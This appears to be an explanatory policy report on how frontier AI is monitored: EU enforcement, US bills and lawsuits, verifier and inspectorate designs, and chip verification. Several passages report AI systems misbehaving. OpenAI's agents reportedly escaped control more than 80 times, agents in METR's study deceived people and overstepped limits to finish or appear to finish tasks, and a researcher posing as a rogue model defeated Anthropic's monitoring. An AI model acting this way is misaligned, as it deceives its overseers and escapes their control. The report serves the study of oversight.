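The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The European Commission alone enforces the duties, through its AI Office. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

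Suppose that the AI Office suspects a model on the European market of being able to break into computer networks. It could proceed as follows:

1. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must give the facts and the reasons. It permits the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to.
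2. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider to hand over the documentation that the Act makes it keep, and any further information needed to judge compliance. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.
3. If the information is insufficient, or if there may be a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
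4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

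The Commission can fine a provider for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to the model, even without proof that the model is dangerous. METR and Transluce, by contrast, can only report that a developer turned down a request. The Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, lower or raise it.

The procedure also leaves a lot of room for negotiation. Before asking for information, access or corrective measures, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A negotiated remedy may arrive sooner than one that lawyers contest for years. But a company that knows its model much better than the regulator does has an advantage in such talks, and the public may not learn what the AI Office originally wanted.

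The Act leaves the details of how evaluations work, and how the Commission selects and involves outside experts, to implementing rules. These details matter because a right to "access" may mean a few days of queries through the customer interface, or it may mean testing the model on the provider's own machines with its safeguards switched off. An evaluator with only the first kind of access might not be able to detect that a model can break into networks.

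The Act is also weakest before a model is released, which is where the American agreements are most ambitious. It applies to providers that place models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. It may therefore not cover a model that a Californian company uses only internally, even if that model is the most capable in existence. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and it is too early to tell how far it will use them against companies that the US government regards as a national asset.

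### State laws in the United States

California and New York have their own laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives no outside body a right to inspect developers, so the state relies largely on what they report.

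New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To a company that spends billions on training, fines of this size matter less than the publicity, unless the state can count many violations.

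Other proposals in California concern the monitors themselves. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have rewarded developers for accepting monitoring, but if a certifier was careless, injured people would have found it harder to win their lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, dealt with the quality of auditors. Its sponsor wanted AI auditors to enrol with the state and wanted the public to be able to report their misconduct.

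State activity will probably grow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress. Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that in the November elections the Democrats gained full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general doesn't have to wait for a new AI law, as California showed two weeks after the elections.

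### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), this was part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at the company. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

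California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two laws that were not written for AI. The first is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He argues that OpenAI's experiments put anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

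The deception claim could give some legal force to companies' voluntary promises. A developer that advertises secure test environments and constant oversight can face a lawsuit if it has neither. Companies may respond by running better tests, but they may also promise less.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. Even so, an order about how OpenAI must run its tests would probably matter more than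 the money.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. This is the company's own figure, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. In the complaint, Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A subpoena is stronger than anything in METR's contract, but an unwilling recipient can still answer it slowly and narrowly. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get records, because a court can order their disclosure and punish a party that disobeys.

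OpenAI denies that it hides its failures. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports it published and to its stronger safeguards. His objection has some merit, because OpenAI let investigators in and disclosed findings that Bonta now cites against it, and other developers may conclude that candour is risky. But publishing selected incidents does not answer questions about the rest. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

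### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

A state lawsuit begins after the damage, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed continuously by private outside organisations with a federal licence. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill. It is numbered H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

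The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; regularly report risks from internal use |
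| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that period | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the verifier would judge whether that framework and the rest of the developer's safety work are good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year and still fail the verifier's assessment.

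Everything turns on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
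- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices. The words "single incident" exclude much more, including a model helping thousands of criminals steal small sums, however large the total, and slow harms such as unemployment.

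The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and unless it caused more than $1 billion in damage, it was not a catastrophe in the bill's sense. But the bill's definition concerns the risk of such harm, so a verifier could treat the escape as evidence that a worse one was foreseeable. OpenAI would have had to report the event anyway, because the bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident whatever the damage.

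The standard that verifiers must apply is more debatable. Under the bill, a developer has reduced risk to an "acceptable" level when its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that could cure diseases may justify risks that a slightly better chatbot would not. But the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, and a catastrophe could harm people who are neither. The bill doesn't say how to compare a cured disease with a small chance of a thousand deaths. It also lets a very useful model carry a very large risk, which gives developers an incentive to predict great benefits.

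### How a verifier would work

An organisation that wanted a licence as a verifier would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff and how it would keep up with the technology. The developer would then have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including models used only internally, as far as the work reasonably required. The verifier would have to disclose any material restriction on access in its report.

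The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have to explain within 14 days how it would correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the corrections were adequate. A redacted version would go online within 30 days after the developer received the report. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary could compare the redactions with the full text.

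These terms would have legal force, unlike those OpenAI granted in November. A developer that obstructed a licensed verifier would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The bill is less strict about who hires the verifier. The developer would choose one from the licensed organisations, so a verifier known for severe reports might get little work. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but a weak one if such failures are rare and they collect fees every year.

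Verifiers would also have almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would dare to assess a model that might cause billions in damage. But immunity removes one reason an ordinary auditor has to be careful. The bill would at least require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

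### Emergency orders and the end of state rules

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

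The power is drastic, but the bill would limit the government too. Every order would have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting it. The government's letter to Anthropic in June, as the company described it, did not explain the concern in any detail. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to avoid the procedure could still claim an export ban had some other purpose, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

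The bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce rules that impose new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting on catastrophic risks. It would probably preempt the central duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers for breaking many of the federal rules, though a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs. General laws that don't target AI developers would survive, so Bonta could presumably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI.

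Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the federal office uses its power. A single set of rules is simpler for developers and could be stronger than anything one state can enforce. But if the office were short of staff or friendly to the industry, states could not fill the gap with their own rules. The bill's thresholds also pose a risk because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, even though better training methods may make it possible to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

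*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for committee work on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues describe the new majority's plans for AI as unsettled. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

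### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different design on 14 July. He wants a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

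Nguyen and colleagues describe how the body Hassabis proposed would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

The design avoids one weakness of the FRONTIER Act, because with only one body, a developer could not choose a lenient verifier. Once membership was compulsory, a developer also could not withdraw its money in protest, as it could from a voluntary pooled fund. But the review would come too late to cover internal use, and the developers with the most to hide could decline to join during the voluntary phase.

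The most familiar objection is that evaluators have a financial reason to favor the developers that pay them. Nguyen and colleagues say this closely resembles the position of rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to be generous because the companies that issued bonds paid them for the ratings. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving its public governors a majority over those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the interests of supposedly public members can shift over time, and the board's priorities with them. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, since members may come from the industry, hope to return to it and share its view of what is reasonable.

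They propose dividing the work so that industry money can't influence the standard. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out and coordinate the evaluations. Conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers would make evaluators less likely to treat the work as a step towards a job with a developer.

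The separation is sensible, but Nguyen and colleagues leave the hardest question open because they do not name a neutral funder. If public money ran short, the body might come to rely on the industry after all. They also want developers to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that developers could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect the body until the agreement ran out, when a developer could again bargain over both unless a statute made them permanent.

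An AI monitor would have a secrecy problem that FINRA never had, because a report on how a model breaks into networks might be useful to a hostile state. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it for this reason, the public would learn little and foreign governments would trust it less, but without any involvement from them, the body might miss dangers that only classified information reveals.

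Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearance would bring in intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. They want to fix the levels of disclosure from the first day because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. Even with limits, readers who saw a public rating without its evidence would have to trust the body that issued it, so that body's independence would matter all the more. The FRONTIER Act exempts the government's copies of reports from freedom-of-information requests but requires the developer to publish a redacted copy with reasons for each omission.

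Foreign governments and the wider public may not accept such a body even if its tests are sound. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to let an organisation funded by American companies decide which models are safe. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and would protect funding for work on privacy and other rights. This could make the body more credible abroad, though each added seat would make it harder to agree on a test before a 30-day review ended.

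The body would also have to admit how little a test can prove. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They propose that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Developers might prefer a simple stamp of approval to show customers, and a body that depended on their money would find it hard to keep refusing.

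## Proposals for an international inspectorate

American and Chinese regulators have no right to enter data centres in each other's countries. If the two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would need to see what the other was doing or rely on a third party that could. No international body can do this yet. Existing bodies may summarise research, compare testing methods or, before long, pass on warnings.

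### A panel, a network and a planned hotline

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration of September 2024, and then negotiated its terms for most of a year. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, notes that all 193 member states backed the founding resolution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says such a panel must balance governments' desire for assessments that fit political realities with scientists' need for freedom from political influence to be credible.

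The UN panel's 40 members serve as individuals and take no instructions from their governments, but the General Assembly appoints them from a list that the Secretary-General draws up. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the list in February 2026. The panel may assess existing research and publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It cannot examine military AI, and it has no right to enter a developer's premises, demand a document or test an unreleased model.

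The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel warned governments that proof may arrive too late to be useful, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same evidence dilemma. The panel's own work has this problem too, because it depends on published research and so learns about internal deployment late or not at all.

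National testing institutes have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as having agreed to form it, including the United States and Britain but not China. The institutes can agree on a good way to test for a dangerous ability and then each use it at home. This saves developers from repeating the same tests in several countries. But the network has only the access its members have, and the British and American institutes still need a developer's permission.

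The planned US-China channel is narrower, but it includes the two countries that matter most. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. On 25 and 26 September, they announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

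According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the United States and China warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed" on 12 November. The presidents met again in Shenzhen a week later, and Trump announced afterwards that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what these would contain or when negotiations would start.

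Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

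A hotline is useful when a government wants to tell the other side something, for example that it did not order an escaped agent's attack on a foreign power grid. It is much less useful when a government wants to hide the incident or the project behind it, a problem that only an inspectorate could address.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Most proposals for an international inspectorate start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Its main inspection powers come from separate agreements with individual states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement covering all its nuclear material.

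The state begins by declaring what material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are designed. The agency then checks the declaration much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 510 kg left, so if inspectors measure 508 kg, 2 kg are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, so this gap alone would not indicate one. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the agency's threshold. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras to help verify that nobody has moved the material.

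If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the director general, who informs the agency's Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot impose sanctions or send troops. The Security Council can, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

Until 1991, inspectors under this system mostly checked whether a state had diverted material it had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the agency regularly inspected its declared material. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings they had not entered at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting for years. The accounts for the declared material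 did not reveal the programme, because accounts can still balance when a state leaves a whole programme out of them.

The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its inspections in stages. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. A year later the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council. In 1997 the members approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Under it, states also declare uranium mines, factories for enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases, and collect dust that may reveal secret enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

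The agency took six years to turn a known failure into a new standard agreement. Its experience shows that an AI inspectorate would need the right to visit undeclared data centres from the start. If inspectors could visit only the data centres on a government's list, that government could train a forbidden model somewhere else.

### Inspecting projects or certifying countries

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect AI companies and their data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology, by helping member states get computing power and skills. Its standards would develop from national rules under which a developer reports a large training run in advance, assesses the risks, protects the model against theft and submits it to outside tests. The agency would check that developers do all of this.

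The inspectorate would start with the easiest checks, such as comparing what companies have promised to publish with what they have published. Later it could monitor chips remotely. For example, it could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Eventually inspectors would enter data centres, test models and check chips for tampering. States would have a material reason to accept these checks, because a separate treaty would allow only those that complied to import the most advanced chips.

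The rival design, which Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its staff would check whether a country had adequate laws, a regulator with enough money and expertise, and a record of enforcing the rules. Other states would put pressure on an uncertified country by refusing products made with its AI and withholding the inputs it needs. Belfield compares the organisation to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for how states oversee their airlines, and to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

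If a developer had a model that could break into computer networks, Belfield's agency could examine the model and the servers that hold it, while the certifying organisation would check whether the national regulator had found the problem and dealt with it. Certification needs far fewer inspectors and exposes fewer secrets, and it suits an industry of private companies because the national regulator already has legal power over them. But a capable regulator may still protect a company that its government regards as a national asset, and certification would catch this only if someone could check the evidence behind the regulator's reports.

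The United States would probably struggle to qualify, since Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any similar law. There would also be doubt about whether China's regulator would report a violation by its own government. Belfield regards the two designs as ends of a spectrum. A mixture looks more promising than either, with certification for most countries and inspections of projects in the few that can train frontier models. Recent estimates put 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, according to the UN panel's figures in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

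### What inspectors could count and check

Scher and Thiergart designed their verification methods for a hard case, in which well-equipped states try to cheat. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. Once they know where the chips are, they can try to establish what the chips are being used for.

One approach is to account for hours of chip use the way nuclear inspectors account for kilograms of material. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator declares its work and inspectors confirm enough of it to account for 7 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours amount to about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly 1/350 of 10^26, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier developer,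 so this data centre could not have hidden a training run of that size in the gap. However, 350 data centres with the same gap could have hidden one together. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites.

To confirm declared work, a verifier could repeat a sample of it and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak what it processes, which would be difficult to build and harder to agree on. Limiting the connections between chips avoids this problem. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a model answering users only sends out text. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow very little data in or out. The group could still serve customers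 but would be of little use for a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

The table summarises the estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024.

| Method | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible at once if states allow access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost any claim, including claims about secret projects | Possible now, with strong precedents |
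| Limits on data flowing in and out | Chips cannot join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Chips that report their own location | Nobody has moved them to another country | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One version in under two years, then fitted to existing chips |
| Tests inside a sealed part of a chip | The tested model is the one in use | Simple versions soon, perhaps not secure against a powerful state |
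| Repeating declared work | The operator's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

An agreement that took effect next year would depend mainly on inspectors visiting buildings and talking to staff, because most of the other methods need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart want work on several of those methods to start long before any treaty exists. Even if inspectors could count training operations perfectly, a limit on training runs would not cover improvements that developers make afterwards. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may one day have to cover post-training and everyday use as well. Inspectors would also still need evaluations to judge whether a model is dangerous, and verification cannot fix an unreliable evaluation.

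### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Most researchers who closely examine the popular comparison between AI and nuclear technology find that it fits badly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. The usual objection is that software is intangible and easy to copy, while uranium is heavy, rare and radioactive. Belfield answers that this describes the finished model but not its training, which requires expensive chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

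Counting chips is in some ways easier than weighing plutonium, because chips are separate items that can carry individual identifiers. But chips emit no radiation, so inspectors can't use instruments to detect a hidden store. And if someone steals or publishes a trained model, others can use it without training their own. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. Controlling chips can therefore slow the creation of new frontier models, but it can't recover one that has been stolen or published.

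Computing power, unlike uranium, also becomes more useful every year. The amount of uranium a bomb needs has changed little since the IAEA settled on its figures, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold that experts regularly revise. They would lower it when a model reached a given level on broad tests with less computing power than earlier models. This would keep the limit up to date for a while, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection. If the threshold fell far enough, the inspectorate would have to monitor ordinary businesses and would lose the advantage of overseeing a concentrated industry.

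### Agreement, speed and secrecy

Critics also say that states shared an understanding of nuclear danger after Hiroshima but have no such understanding of AI. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier models could threaten national security, and that tests will show how serious the threat is. Belfield is probably right about the trend, but history suggests that agreement on the danger isn't enough. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Both superpowers knew what the bomb could do, and the plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to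 stop other countries from getting the bomb.

A limit on AI today could look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow, because the United States has much more computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An agreement would have to offer China more than a guaranteed second place and the United States something worth more than its lead.

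The NPT also exempts its most powerful members from the kinds of obligations an AI treaty would impose on them. It lets five states, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and those states accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, and a referral to the Security Council would be pointless because either could veto any action. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer precedent. If one side violated those treaties, the other's main sanction was to stop complying too.

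Speed is a more practical difficulty. The IAEA's rules at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency took four decades to acquire its present powers. AI developers can replace a leading model within months. Belfield expects the new agency to grow step by step as the IAEA did, which is realistic about diplomacy but hard to reconcile with the pace of AI development. A treaty could save time by fixing only the principles and letting a technical body change thresholds and methods, as the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the AI Act. States would then have to accept rules they hadn't seen when they signed, and a government that distrusts international regulation is unlikely to do so. Friendly countries could instead prepare early by running trial inspections, which need no treaty and would show which methods work before anyone depended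 on them.

Inspectors could also leak what they see. An inspector at a data centre might learn how a company trains its models or find a way to steal one. A full list of sites would also help an air force choose targets, a risk that governments will weigh after the strikes on Osirak and Iran. The IAEA has handled confidential information since its beginning, but an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied and carried away. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China in which sharing the more complex safety technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

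Engineers can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. A chip could report only its general location, a secure processor could confirm that a job matches its description without revealing its content, and limits on data flow require no access to the model. But most of the methods that protect secrets best still need development, and those available today require foreign inspectors inside the data centre. Governments could start with measures that require no access to code or models, such as counting chips, watching the doors and checking cables. A rival would learn the data centre's size, which it can often already estimate from satellite images and power use, but not how the developer trains its models.

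## What monitors have found, missed and caused

No international inspectorate exists, so the record of monitoring comes from nonprofits that developers let in, government testers, and developers that reviewed their own past tests. Nearly all of it dates from 2026, and a large part concerns a few weeks in July.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

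METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To judge what agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent's actions. As for motive, agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken drastic steps to gain lasting power.

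Some of the evidence on opportunity came from an experiment in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas the most advanced models have to work through hard problems in text that a monitor can read. METR thinks a monitor with access to the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately.

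METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It was more confident that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its broad access let it state this upper limit without the caveats in its earlier work. It expected the limit to rise substantially within months.

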